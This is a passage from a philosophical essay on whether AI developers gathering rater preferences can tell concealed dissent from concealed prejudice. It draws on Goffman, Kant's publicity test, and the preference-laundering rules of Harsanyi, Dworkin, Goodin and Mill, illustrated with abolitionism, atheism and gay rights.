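Because these examples are hand-picked, the score of two to three doesn't show how often the criterion errs. To find that out, researchers would need to ask hidden dissenters and hidden racists the same questions about their motives. Plant and Devine's scales cover only prejudice. Researchers could write a parallel pair to measure whether people hide religious doubt because others would be angry or because doubting offends their own values, but the studies described here don't make that comparison. In the United States today, shame may well be more common among people with racial biases than among dissenters, in which case it would be slight evidence that a hidden view is a prejudice. Shame would probably have been misleading evidence in the Missouri of Twain's childhood.

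### Counting only what people endorse on reflection

A better criterion would be whether the holder stands by the view after thinking about it, rather than whether they hid it from fear or from shame. This idea draws heavily on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to be moved by the craving. Treating the craving as his preference would then seem to miss what he wants. Similarly, a developer could ask raters to consider their views calmly, in light of the relevant facts and the effects on other people, and count only the views they still endorse.

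This improves on the motive criterion because it screens out disowned bias even if the person hadn't noticed it. Someone who had never realised that he favoured white applicants could look at the pattern and reject it. It may also let in some ashamed dissenters, since the woman who prays for her doubts to go away might, with time and better information, decide the doubts were right. Clarke thinks the real lesson of Huck's story is the importance of conscious moral deliberation, which Huck gives up when he decides to do whatever comes handiest.

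But it would not help with Huck as he is. He deliberates about Jim as well as he can and concludes that he should turn him in. Holton quotes Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who say that readers take Huck's decision to protect Jim anyway as a sign that he is a good boy at heart. If they are right, what a person endorses can be a worse guide to what he cares about than what he does in a crisis.

The criterion also lets through bigotry that people endorse. Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, was a serious philosopher who argued carefully that people deserve eternal torment. He reasoned that God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against him is infinitely bad and calls for infinite punishment, and he added that the saved would rejoice at the sight. Arpaly imagines a man called Ron, who sincerely wants to do the right thing but holds the racist principle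 that killing is wrong only when the victim is a Jew, and who spares a Jewish woman for that reason. Reflection may even strengthen bigotry. The psychologists David Myers and George Bishop found that when prejudiced white people discussed racial questions with one another, they became more prejudiced, while less prejudiced people became less so. Talking with like-minded people differs from thinking alone, but people often reach their considered views that way.

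The developer could set a stricter standard for reflection. Some racism rests on false beliefs about crime or intelligence, which good information might correct. Experience can also change people's principles. Bennett cites the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became something close to a pacifist, and he recommends checking one's principles against one's sympathies. But he admits that principles should sometimes override sympathy, and that nobody can coherently call their own morality bad while accepting it. A segregationist who has read the evidence, met the people concerned and kept his opinion will say that he has reflected enough. The developer can accept that and count his view. If she insists that proper reflection would have changed his mind, she is using her own judgement of segregation to decide when reflection is complete, which makes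 the standard a content criterion.

The sameness argument survives the partial success of the reflective endorsement test, though with a narrower scope. The test isn't strictly a concealment criterion, since a developer could also apply it to opinions that people state openly. And the sameness argument covers only views that people really hold, which arguably leaves out a bias that its owner rejects. It would be wrong to claim that all concealed prejudice is like dissent, because an aversive racist and a secret abolitionist differ in a way that matters. But a segregationist and an abolitionist would pass the test equally well if both had thought hard, believed they were right and kept quiet for fear of their neighbours.

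## Whether the manner of hiding tells them apart

Conduct is often easier to observe than motive, so a developer who can't tell why people hide a view could look at how they hide it: whether they lie or just keep quiet, whom they confide in, what reasons they give when they feel safe, and whether their plans would still work if everyone knew about them.

### Techniques of concealment

The sociologist Erving Goffman described most of the techniques in *Stigma* (1963). He called a person "discreditable" if others would think less of him for something they can't see, and "passing" when they assume he doesn't have it. Passing takes constant attention. Goffman quotes a nearly blind young man who noted the colour of a girl's dress each morning so he could pick her out later that day. Passing can also be humiliating. Peter Wildeblood, a British journalist imprisoned for homosexual offences in 1954,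 hated himself for laughing at jokes about "queers" and inventing conquests of women.

Goffman thought that a discreditable person moves between three kinds of place. In some, he would be expelled if his secret came out. In others, people who know his secret carefully act as if it didn't matter. He can relax only in what Goffman called back places, among people who share his secret or don't mind it. Goffman applied these ideas to gay men, former prisoners, stutterers and prostitutes without asking which of them deserved any disgrace.

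Later research on gay people found much the same techniques. James Woods, who interviewed about 70 gay professional men for *The Corporate Closet* (1993), found that some invented girlfriends, some dodged personal questions and some came out to colleagues they trusted. In a 1998 study of Harvard students, Deborrah Frable and her colleagues found that students with a hidden stigma, including those who were gay, felt better about themselves when they were with others like them.

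The sociologists Pete Simi and Robert Futrell studied how white-power activists in the United States hide their views. For a 2004 article they interviewed 56 activists and observed groups in Idaho, the Southwest and Southern California. They continued the fieldwork until 2014 for their book *American Swastika*. To gain access, they listened without reacting and set their own moral views aside. An outline of their 2009 article, posted on the student-notes site GoConqr, lists "strategic silence", "selective disclosure" and "false fronts" among the activists' techniques. The activists felt uncomfortable hiding something so important to them, and experienced each small disclosure as an act of resistance.

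| Technique | Gay people | White-power activists |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Avoiding questions about home life | Keeping off race with relatives and at work |
| False front | Inventing a girlfriend | Acting at work or school like someone with ordinary politics |
| Selective disclosure | Telling a trusted colleague | Revealing some of their activism to some people |
| Protected places | Gay bars and private parties | Activists' homes, informal parties, rallies and websites |

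Even the concepts used to study hidden white supremacism come from research on people with very different politics. Social scientists use "free space" for a setting where marginalised groups can voice opposition, such as Black churches in the civil rights movement. Simi and Futrell (2020), in *Active Abeyance, Political Opportunity, and the "New" White Supremacy*, also borrow the idea of "abeyance", which Verta Taylor developed to explain how American feminism survived the years after the Second World War. They argue that white supremacists similarly withdrew from public campaigning for two decades and kept their networks alive in private.

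These activists had joined a movement and agreed to let sociologists watch them, so they may differ from most people who hide racism. Leslie Picca and Joe Feagin's *Two-Faced Racism* (2007), which draws on diaries by more than 600 white students, suggests that people outside organised groups also have back places. Many students described white friends who told racist jokes among themselves but were careful when a Black person was present.

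The two groups hide in similar ways but for different purposes. Woods's executives mostly wanted to keep their jobs and their colleagues' respect. Futrell told the Las Vegas Sun that some white-power activists seek good jobs to infiltrate institutions and start a revolution from within, and that hiding makes them feel powerful. Simi and Futrell describe white-power activists turning in 2016 to more open advocacy, recruitment and violence.

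These differences matter a great deal in deciding which views to act on, but they wouldn't reliably identify dissent. The Mattachine Society recruited in secret too. John Brown, who believed slavery had to end, led the killing of five proslavery settlers in Kansas in 1856, and three years later he raided a federal arsenal with money from secret backers. A developer could reasonably refuse to help anyone like Brown plan an attack. But she would be judging what he planned to do, and most people who shared his opinion of slavery never attacked anyone.

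### Whether holders give reasons

Someone with a considered objection can usually give reasons for it, while a prejudice may be little more than dislike. A developer could promise anonymity, ask people to explain their hidden views and give weight only to those who offer reasons.

Prejudiced people can easily satisfy this rule. In *Impression Management for the Thinking Racist* (1999), the sociologist Mitch Berbrier described white supremacists who adopted an intellectual style to escape the stereotype of the ignorant, hateful bigot. They disowned hatred and presented their position as the product of study. Some probably believed their own arguments, so a check for sincerity wouldn't have excluded them. The milder style didn't make the ideas safe, either. Futrell and Simi point out that many observers didn't expect the "cleaned up" white nationalism of the Council of Conservative Citizens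 to motivate violence. It directly inspired Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston in 2015.

The rule would also favour people with more practice at arguing. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, wrote books defending slavery, while Mark Twain, at ten, couldn't have explained why the killing of a slave seemed wrong to him.

A stricter version would check whether the person's conclusion depends on the reasons given. The developer could correct a factual claim and see whether the conclusion changes. If a man says he wants immigrants deported because of crime, accepts figures showing that they commit less crime than citizens, and then gives another reason to deport them, crime was probably not what bothered him. This test is useful for checking factual claims, and is much harder to pass by copying an academic tone.

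But some of the best dissenters would fail this stricter rule. Good evidence that slavery made white people rich would have removed Hinton Helper's main objection to it. William Lloyd Garrison might have dropped an argument about wages if someone had refuted it, but he would have gone on opposing slavery because he thought it was a sin. The rule would therefore make Helper, who wanted Black people out of the country, look more reasonable than Garrison. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide that Garrison was right not to let economics settle the question, which means judging his moral view.

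### Whether the view grows once people can voice it

Another idea is to wait, because a view that people can defend openly will perhaps spread if it is justified and shrink under criticism if it isn't. Support for same-sex marriage fits this well. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported it in 1996 and about 70 per cent in the early 2020s, after many gay people had come out to their families and colleagues.

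Prejudice can spread in the same way. The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932. Both elections used secret ballots, so fear of the neighbours is a poor explanation for the low 1928 figure. Many voters had other reasons for supporting the party, such as unemployment, but a developer who judged views by their growth would have had to count the result in the party's favour.

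Some historians think Hitler released an antisemitism that many Germans had been suppressing. In an interview, Next Big Idea Club's *A Constitutional Law Scholar on How Everyday People Preserve Freedom*, Sunstein calls this too simple and says that Nazism was much more the development of a new norm. The evidence suggests that both happened. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that towns that had murdered their Jews during the Black Death were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s, so part of the hatred was very old. But they also found from surveys in 1996 and 2006 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Nazi schools and youth groups seem to have created prejudice these children would not otherwise have had.

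Sunstein (2018), in *Growing Outrage*, uses two incidents to show the difference between releasing a hidden preference and creating a new one. In the late 1980s he saw an older professor stroking a student's hair, and told her afterwards that the professor should not have done it. She said it was fine. Half an hour later she came to his office in tears and said that the professor did it all the time and it was horrible. She had been hiding her anger, and weaker norms of deference would have released it. The second incident concerned Harvard Law School's seal, which came from a slaveowner. Hardly anyone objected to the seal before 2014, but students then protested, and the school dropped it in 2016. Those students had not been hiding an opinion about the seal, although their new objection drew on what they already thought about racism.

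Separating the two requires anonymous measurements before and after a norm changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people who voice a view rises from 10 to 40 per cent, while the share who hold it privately rises from 25 to 30 per cent. If nobody pretended to hold the view before the change and nobody hides it afterwards, the 30-point rise divides as follows:

- release of hidden views: 25 − 10 = 15 points
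- new private belief: 30 − 25 = 5 points
- pretence: 40 − 30 = 10 points

So half of the apparent growth comes from people who already held the view, and a third comes from people who still don't hold it.

A developer with such figures could count only released views, in case the new ones are just fashion. That would not separate dissent from prejudice either. The student's anger was a released view, but so was much of the hostility to immigrants that news of Trump's local victory brought out in Pittsburgh. The rule would also exclude good preferences that new norms create. Sunstein cites the historian Gordon Wood, who argues that many ordinary people in colonial America accepted that they were inferior to gentlemen until republican ideas changed their minds. Sunstein acknowledges that it is hard to know whether they had really accepted it, but if they had, the rule would have ignored their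 new belief in equality.

Growth also depends partly on luck. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic demonstration in 1978, with a crowd of 100 people who each join a riot once enough others have. The same reasoning applies to speaking up. If one person speaks whatever happens, another speaks once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99, everyone ends up speaking. But if the person who needed one example is replaced by someone who needs two, the first speaker gets no support and the other 99 stay silent. The two crowds hold almost exactly the same opinions, and the result doesn't depend on whether those opinions are decent. Sunstein thinks small accidents like this may explain why a norm of discrimination collapses in one community and survives in another much like it.

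Besides, the developer has to choose training data before anyone can know which views will grow. If a popular chatbot then repeats a view to millions of people, that will be part of the reason the view grows.

### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret plans in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, a plan that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would make it fail or inevitably provoke everyone to resist it. One of his examples is a government that means to break its treaties whenever its survival is at stake. It couldn't announce this, because other states would stop making treaties with it.

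Kant also used the test to condemn rebellion. He argued that a people setting up a government could not openly reserve the right to overthrow their ruler, because then he would not really be their ruler. Kant concluded that rebellion is wrong, although he thought that a deposed tyrant suffers no injustice. The tyrant can announce in advance that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. Kant saw that strong rulers have little need to conceal their plans, and warned that a principle that can be made public is not necessarily just. Slaveholders, for example, published their unjust rules as laws.

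A person may need secrecy to avoid punishment or to make a plan work, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. Jean Meslier hid his atheism because others would have punished him for it. A swindler hides that his shares are worthless because nobody would buy them otherwise. Without the risk of punishment, Meslier could have told his parishioners what he thought, but the swindler would still have to lie. So a developer might excuse secrecy that only protects people from punishment, and distrust any view or plan that works only if hidden.

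A network that hides people escaping from slavery and moves them north at night fails the test as Kant stated it, because slave catchers would be waiting if its members published the route. If nobody would punish the helpers or seize the people they help, the fugitives could leave by daylight and the network would not need secrecy.

A manager who advertises equal treatment but throws away every application from a Black person also fails Kant's version, because applicants would sue if he announced what he was doing. But if nobody would punish or obstruct him, he could say openly that he hires only white people, as many American employers did in job advertisements before the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

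| Plan | If announced as things stand | If announced where nobody would punish or obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Escape network | Fails | Works |
| Covert discriminator | Fails | Works |

Both plans fail Kant's version and pass the more lenient one. Describing the plans more generally doesn't distinguish them either, because abolitionists and segregationists both announced their general principles. Abolitionists said openly that people should help fugitives, and Frederick Douglass complained in his autobiography that some helpers had turned the underground railroad into an "upperground" one by talking so freely.

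Whom people hide from can help tell the two cases apart, but only if we also judge who is being wronged. The manager's secrecy seems worse because he hides from the applicants he is harming, while the network hides from pursuers. But the network also hid from slaveholders, who said it was harming them by stealing their property. We can set their complaint aside only by judging that nobody can own another person.

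Kant's word "public" raises a similar difficulty. Zilber (2016), in *Zum Geständnisse zu bringen*, argues that the notion is hard to treat as either purely abstract or wholly empirical. If the public is whoever is listening, an antislavery plan might pass in Boston and fail in Charleston. If it is an imagined public of reasonable people, somebody has to decide what they would accept.

Kant added a positive principle, that plans which need publicity to succeed agree with both justice and politics. Meslier's manuscript would meet this test, since he wrote it to be read after his death. A racist leaflet also needs readers, so a developer couldn't use the principle alone to decide what AI should learn from.

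The test is still useful for some proposals about what an AI system should do. Suppose a rater wants a chatbot to secretly give women worse career advice. Even if no law forbade this, the plan would depend on secrecy, because women who knew would ignore the advice or use another chatbot. A developer could refuse the request because of the deception. But the same rater could propose that the chatbot openly tell women to stay at home, and that plan doesn't depend on secrecy.

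### Why a known criterion invites imitation

Any rule that gives some views more influence also gives people a reason to make their own views look like the favored ones. Suppose a developer wants to hear from persecuted dissenters, and gives extra weight to anyone who reports fear, argues calmly and complains of censorship. Prejudiced people who learn of this can do all three. For example, a rater could claim that he would lose his job if his employer knew his views.

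White supremacists have long presented themselves as victims. David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, named his organisation the National Association for the Advancement of White People, after the civil rights group the NAACP. In a study published in 2000, Berbrier found white supremacists claiming that whites suffer discrimination, lose their rights, face stigma for expressing pride, lose their self-esteem and will eventually disappear as a race. Scientia's *Ideology, White Supremacy, and Violence in America* describes the criminologist Deena Isom's research on such ideas of white victimhood and their implications beyond extremist groups.

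Much of this may not be deliberate deceit, so detecting lies wouldn't solve the developer's problem. Some of these people sincerely believe that they are victims, and they are right that others would shun them for their opinions, as Simi and Futrell's fieldwork confirms.

Even moderate imitation can make a helpful sign of dissent useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 hidden views, fear of prison marked 60 dissenting views and 180 prejudiced ones. If half of the other 720 prejudiced people learn to claim that fear, it marks 540 prejudiced views. The chance that a marked view is dissent then falls from 25 to 10 per cent, the same as for a hidden view picked at random.

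The developer could rely on signs that people would have to suffer to fake, such as a prison sentence for expressing a view. Few people would go to prison to influence a chatbot. But suffering for a view mainly proves commitment to it, and David Irving went to prison for denying the Holocaust. Relying on such signs would also exclude most of the people the developer is looking for, who kept quiet to avoid punishment.

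She could also keep the rule secret. That might work for a while, as it does for spam filters, though people may guess the rule from how the system behaves. Keeping it secret would be awkward to defend, because a secret rule about whose opinions count is itself a plan that works only if hidden.

### Combining weak signs

None of this proves that the manner of hiding carries no information. Several signs might each be slightly more common among dissenters: fear of other people with little shame, factual claims that change with the evidence, and aims that don't require deceiving the people they affect. Suppose that each is 1.5 times as common in hidden dissent as in hidden prejudice, and that a tenth of hidden views are dissent. If the signs are independent within each group, a view with all three has odds of

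(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.375

which is a 27 per cent chance of being dissent. If the signs always occur together, they count only once, and the chance is 14 per cent. Either figure could help a developer choose which hidden views to read first, but not which to act on.

The figure of 1.5 is invented, because the research on gay people and on white-power activists describes techniques without measuring how often comparable groups use them. Researchers could estimate the real figure by interviewing people who hide various views in the same country and the same kinds of job. A separate panel would sort the views by content. The researchers would then remove every mention of the subject from the transcripts and ask other people to guess which kind of view each speaker was hiding. With about 200 transcripts, half of each kind, they would have a good chance of distinguishing 60 per cent accuracy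 from random guessing.

They would then need to repeat the study with new participants who were told which signs the guessers looked for and were paid if the guessers took them for dissenters. If accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the signs would be usable only while nobody had a reason to fake them.

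## Whether only the content of a view can decide

If neither the reason for hiding a view nor the way it is hidden reliably shows whether it deserves influence, a developer may have to judge its content. Philosophers and economists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. Utilitarians who want policy to satisfy as many preferences as possible have to decide how to treat people's desire for others to suffer. Four well-known rules specify which preferences or policies to rule out.

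### What each rule removes, and why

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up everyone's preferences, in a chapter that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He would first correct each person's preferences for false information and careless reasoning, much as the reflective endorsement test does. Then he would exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that we have a duty to satisfy other people's preferences only because we wish them well, and that wishing a man well can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else out of spite. The spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, and his other preferences still count. Harsanyi acknowledged that utilitarians lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

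According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. In an example from Sen and Williams's introduction, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. Dworkin would count the first wish and ignore the second.

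Dworkin thought that counting external preferences gives some people more than their share. Suppose, to use his example with invented numbers, that a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. There are 40 swimmers, 50 theatregoers and 20 people who would use neither but admire athletes. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the pool wins by 60 to 50, and each swimmer's wish has in effect counted one and a half times. The result is the same if the 20 vote for the pool because they despise actors.

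Dworkin's rule therefore excludes kind preferences as well as cruel ones. In a July 1976 reply to letters in The New York Review of Books, he said that external preferences are not bad in themselves and that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He objected only to justifying a policy by how many people hold such preferences.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed "laundering" preferences, which means removing some of them before adding up the rest. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, tries to justify this as far as possible by what people themselves want. He gives five grounds:

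- A person's choice may misrepresent what she wants, for example because she lacked information.
- People may agree to give up their wishes to interfere with one another, provided that everyone else does the same.
- A person may wish that she did not have the preference.
- A preference may conflict with something else she is committed to, whether or not she admits it. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt probably has plans that depend on his staying healthy.
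- We add up people's preferences because we sympathise with them, so it makes no sense to include a wish to make them suffer. (Goodin takes this from Harsanyi.)

Goodin contrasts laundering with legal rights. A right to worship, which he calls an output filter, stops a government from closing chapels even if most people want them closed. Laundering is an input filter, because it keeps the wish to close them out of the count. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that weighs a wish to humiliate someone has already insulted that person, even if a right then protects them.

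John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), is closer to an output filter. Under it, society may force a person to do something against his will only to prevent harm to others. This rules out policies that make people live as their neighbours think they should, however many neighbours want this. Mill knew that almost everything we do affects someone, so in a passage that Goodin quotes, he limited the relevant harms to those against interests that, by law or "tacit understanding", ought to be rights.

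Mill's justification is mostly about consequences, according to Crooked Timber's *Other-regarding preferences* (2003). On this reading, everyone does better in the long run if society leaves people a private sphere, even when making them conform would please more people in the short run. Once a society has placed marriage in that sphere and given gay people equal rights, it should disregard the discomfort of those who dislike gay couples marrying. Mill also thought a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's annoyance at it deserve very different weight, like an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it. But this comparison assumes we already know who the rightful owner is, and slaveholders also claimed to be rightful owners.

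### The same views, judged then and now

People who punished abolitionists, atheists and gay people usually claimed to be preventing harm. John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1837 that ending slavery would drench the country in blood. John Locke argued for religious toleration in 1689 but excluded atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. In 1950 a Senate subcommittee warned that gay officials would corrupt young colleagues.

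As people understand harm today, Mill's rule excludes a segregationist's demand for separate schools but none of the three kinds of dissent. It would have permitted action against all three under the understanding of harm at the time. Mill required a definite harm to someone, which might have protected a quiet atheist, but anyone who believed Locke could have called the risk to contracts and trials definite enough.

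Better information would not have removed the whole difference. Locke was wrong about atheists, and evidence could have corrected him. But slaveholders were right that abolition would cost them a great deal, since the people they held would have sold for about three billion dollars at 1860 prices. Calhoun's forecast of bloodshed also came true, although the slaveholding states started the war. We dismiss the owners' loss today mainly because we don't think anyone can own a person, so relying on "tacit understanding" would have led to a different answer in Charleston in 1835 than it does today.

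Goodin's grounds are just as flexible. White southerners could present the second as a bargain in which nobody interferes with anyone else's property, which would make an abolitionist a meddler, though the enslaved had no part in the bargain. Goodin recognises that majorities will never need some minorities to protect them in return, and says that only moral principle can explain why a majority would protect those minorities. On the third ground, a psychiatrist in the 1950s could set aside a gay patient's wish for a boyfriend if the patient wished he were straight. On the fourth, a minister in Edinburgh in 1697 could say that Thomas Aikenhead, like everyone else, needed salvation even more than health, whatever he thought he wanted.

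Goodin also suggests that legislatures should bar racist arguments from debate while leaving people free to make them elsewhere. He concedes that this would be largely a polite fiction, since racist laws could still pass, but he thinks such gestures protect people's self-respect. The US House of Representatives used a similar device against abolitionists from 1836 to 1844, when its rules set antislavery petitions aside without discussion.

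Goodin argues that people also launder their own preferences when they decide things together, because some arguments are hard to make in public. He cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and gave more weight to the community as the discussion went on. An anonymous survey would miss this improvement. But the same pressure can suppress good arguments, as it did in Charleston in 1835, when nobody could make the case against slavery in public.

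Harsanyi's rule depends less on ideas of harm, because it concerns motives. A judge who thought atheism dangerous could still see that a particular atheist wished nobody ill. But motives are easy to misread. Many southerners, for example, thought abolitionists hated them. It also seems awkward today that the rule would exclude an enslaved man's wish to see his owner punished, because resentment is on Harsanyi's list, though it would count his wish to be free. The rule would not exclude the view of a segregationist who sincerely believed that separation was best for everyone, because he would have no malice.

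Dworkin's rule gives nearly the same results in both periods, because deciding whose life a preference concerns doesn't require estimating harm. It always counts an atheist's wish to stay away from church and a gay clerk's wish to keep his job, but never a white abolitionist's wish that other people should be free or the married colleague's support for the clerk.

This can change who wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district has 30 enslaved people, 10 slaveholders and 60 others, of whom 40 want abolition and 20 want slavery to continue. If everyone's preferences count, abolition wins 70 to 30. If the preferences of the 60 are external, Dworkin's rule removes them and abolition still wins, 30 to 10. But nobody in the 1830s would have surveyed the enslaved. Among free people, abolition wins 40 to 30 without the rule and loses 10 to 0 with it.

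Even a survey that included enslaved people might not have recorded what they wanted. Frederick Douglass described how they learned to call their masters kind, and Sen and Williams point out that a severely oppressed person may lack the courage even to desire freedom. A rule that ignores other people's concern for the oppressed relies entirely on what the oppressed say they want.

Dworkin could reply that wanting to own someone is also a wish about that person's life, so the slaveholders' preferences should not count either. Critics have doubted that anyone can clearly separate personal preferences from external ones. For example, a white student may want white classmates, which is a wish about his own education that depends on what he thinks of other people. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses such personal preferences based on external ones separately.

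| Rule | Dissent it removes on a present-day view | Dissent it removes on the view of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: no malice, envy or resentment | Enslaved people's wish to see their owners punished | The same, and any abolitionism that looks like hatred |
| Dworkin: no external preferences | Free people's opposition to slavery; straight people's support for gay rights | The same |
| Goodin: laundered preferences | Little | Abolitionism, atheism and some gay people's wishes for themselves |
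| Mill: coercion only to prevent harm | None | All three, if people believe the warnings |

Dworkin also has a better reply, that abolitionists did not need their preferences counted because they had an argument. Michael Winger, a correspondent of his, objected in 1976 that welfare and charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin answered that personal preferences alone or fairness might justify a welfare programme, and that the programme's popularity adds nothing to the argument from fairness. A developer who followed him would consider whether slavery is unjust instead of counting abolitionists. But somebody has to judge the argument, and President Jackson or his postmaster general would have rejected it. Dworkin's rule keeps the majority's morality out of the count, but whoever assesses the arguments may still apply that morality.

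### Whether a view denies others the standing its holder claims

A narrower test might avoid relying on the majority's morality. The developer would check only whether a view denies some people a right that its holder claims for himself, such as the right not to be owned, to vote, or to say what he thinks. The standard comes from the holder's own claims, so the developer would not need a theory of harm or have to decide which motives are malicious.

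The test gives sensible results on most of the views discussed so far. A slaveholder's view fails because he claims freedom for himself and denies it to others. An atheist passes if he wants the same liberty to speak that Christians have, but he would fail if he also wanted to ban their services. Supporters of gay rights pass because they ask that gay people keep their jobs on the same terms as everyone else. Even a panel that thought atheism or homosexuality harmful could see that neither demand for equal treatment takes from anyone a standing that others keep.

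Abolition is a harder case. A slaveholder could complain that an abolitionist expects the law to protect his own house and shop but not the slaveholder's property. The abolitionist can answer that he doesn't claim to own people himself. Both are describing the abolitionist's position, and to choose between their descriptions, a panel has to decide whether a person can be property.

Segregationists used a similar ambiguity. A law that keeps Black children out of white schools and white children out of Black schools can be described as treating both groups alike. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring separate railway carriages, and said that if Black people saw the law as a badge of inferiority, this was their own interpretation. The test catches segregation only if we consider the law's purpose and its effects on people as well as its wording.

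Defenders of slavery also said that the people they held were incapable of governing themselves. People deny young children a vote without thinking this hypocritical, so the test has to allow for relevant differences. The test has an advantage over the other rules here, because claims about capacity are mostly factual. Douglass's autobiography, published in 1845, was evidence against the defenders' claim. A panel of white southerners might have ignored it, but evidence could have shown that they were mistaken.

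The test helps less when both sides claim equal standing. Dworkin wrote about two such claims in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. Heman Sweatt, who was Black, applied in 1945 to the University of Texas law school, which refused him because state law allowed it to admit only whites. Marco DeFunis, who was Jewish, applied to the University of Washington law school in 1970. The school rejected him, although his grades and test scores would have got him in if he had belonged to one of several minorities it favoured. Both men said the state had denied them the equal protection of its laws.

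Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment, which means getting the same share of something, from treatment as an equal, which means receiving the same concern and respect. If one of his two children is dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine would not show them equal concern. He thinks DeFunis had a right only to treatment as an equal, so the school could turn him down if it gave his loss full weight and reasonably expected a larger gain for the community. But Texas could have made a similar argument for rejecting Sweatt. Law firms might not have wanted Black lawyers because the firms' clients would leave, and alumni might have stopped donating to the school. Dworkin answers that those gains depend on other people's prejudices, which are external preferences or follow from them.

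The equal-standing test alone doesn't decide DeFunis's case, because the views for and against racial preferences both pass. Opponents want the same admissions rule for every applicant, and supporters want a fair chance for people whom earlier rules shut out. Nor does the test settle the disagreement between Kuran and Farrell about hidden opposition to affirmative action, since that view passes whether a person holds it out of principle or uses the principle to hide his racism. This is probably the right result for a test of content, which excludes views that deny others' standing and leaves the rest to ordinary argument.

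A Colorado case shows that the result can depend entirely on how a view is described. In 2012 a baker, Jack Phillips, refused on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. The couple wanted the service any other couple would get, while Phillips could say he wanted only the freedom to decline a message he disagreed with. Colorado had allowed other bakers to refuse cakes that condemned same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court ruled for Phillips in 2018 on the narrow ground that state officials had been hostile to his religion. In disputes about abortion, people disagree about whether a fetus has any standing that could be denied, and a test that starts from equal standing can't settle that question.

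### Hearing a view and acting on it

Mill would have objected to using any of these rules, including his own, to decide which opinions get a hearing. In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that anyone who silences an opinion because it is false assumes that he cannot be wrong. Silencing it because it is harmful makes the same assumption, since people can be wrong about harm too. His example is Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the wisest and gentlest rulers in history, but who persecuted Christians because he believed they would destroy society. Mill adds that a mistaken opinion often contains some truth that the accepted one lacks, and that people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it.

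Mill also objected to excluding people for the opinions they declare. English courts in the 1850s could refuse evidence from anyone who did not profess belief in God and an afterlife, and in 1857 a London magistrate would not hear a foreigner's complaint of theft for this reason. The rule was supposed to keep out liars, but Mill pointed out that courts still accepted every atheist who was willing to lie and rejected only the honest ones. A developer who dismissed raters for their declared opinions would likewise lose the honest ones and keep those who hid their views, and would learn less about what the remaining raters thought.

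Mill agreed that people should act on their best judgement, which answers the objection that governments can't wait until they are infallible. But he distinguished treating an opinion as true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity to do so, from treating it as true to stop anyone from trying to refute it. He also thought the freedom to express an opinion depends on the circumstances. For example, a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment.

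So Mill's argument supports surfacing every view, but it allows a developer to consider a view's content when deciding whether to serve it. Mistakes about which views to serve are easier to correct than mistakes about which to surface. Suppose someone had used a veiled question in Charleston in 1835, published the number of white people who privately opposed slavery, and then refused to act on it. The refusal would have been wrong, but others could still have used the number, and the hidden opponents would have learned they were not alone. If the survey had left out slavery as too dangerous a subject, nobody would have known there was anything to reconsider.

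Mill wanted people to hear the case for an opinion, preferably from someone who believes it, but his argument doesn't cover the harm that can come from publishing how many people hold it. The numbers can embolden people who share a prejudice, as the news of Trump's local victory did in Pittsburgh. A developer might therefore publish the arguments for a hidden prejudice, with replies, and withhold the numbers. But in Riyadh accurate numbers helped women look for work, and a developer who released only the figures she welcomed would be deciding by content what people may learn about one another.

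## What follows for collecting preferences to guide AI

A developer who accepts that she has to judge some views by their content must still decide which answers to collect and when to judge them. She could use only the views people state openly. She could collect private answers and either count them all or remove some for their content before counting the rest. Or she could collect and report every view, and decide separately which ones the system will follow.

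The 2012 survey by Coffman and colleagues provides figures for comparing these designs. When asked directly, 113 of every 1,000 participants said they were not heterosexual, and 162 said they would be unhappy with an openly gay manager. The veiled estimates were 186 and 270.

| Design | People who are not heterosexual | People unhappy with a gay manager |
|---|---|---|
| Count only public answers | Counts 113, misses 73 | Counts 162, misses 108 |
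| Count all private answers | Counts 186 | Counts 270 |
| Screen private answers by content | Counts 186 | Finds 270, counts none |
| Report everything, decide separately | Reports 186; influence depends on the decision | Reports 270; influence depends on the decision |

The same veil reveals 73 more people who are not heterosexual and 108 more who would dislike having a gay manager. The developer could avoid finding the 108 by not asking about gay managers, but then she would be choosing which hidden views to look for based on their content. These figures are rough and come from an unrepresentative sample, and a hidden identity is only a stand-in for a hidden conviction.

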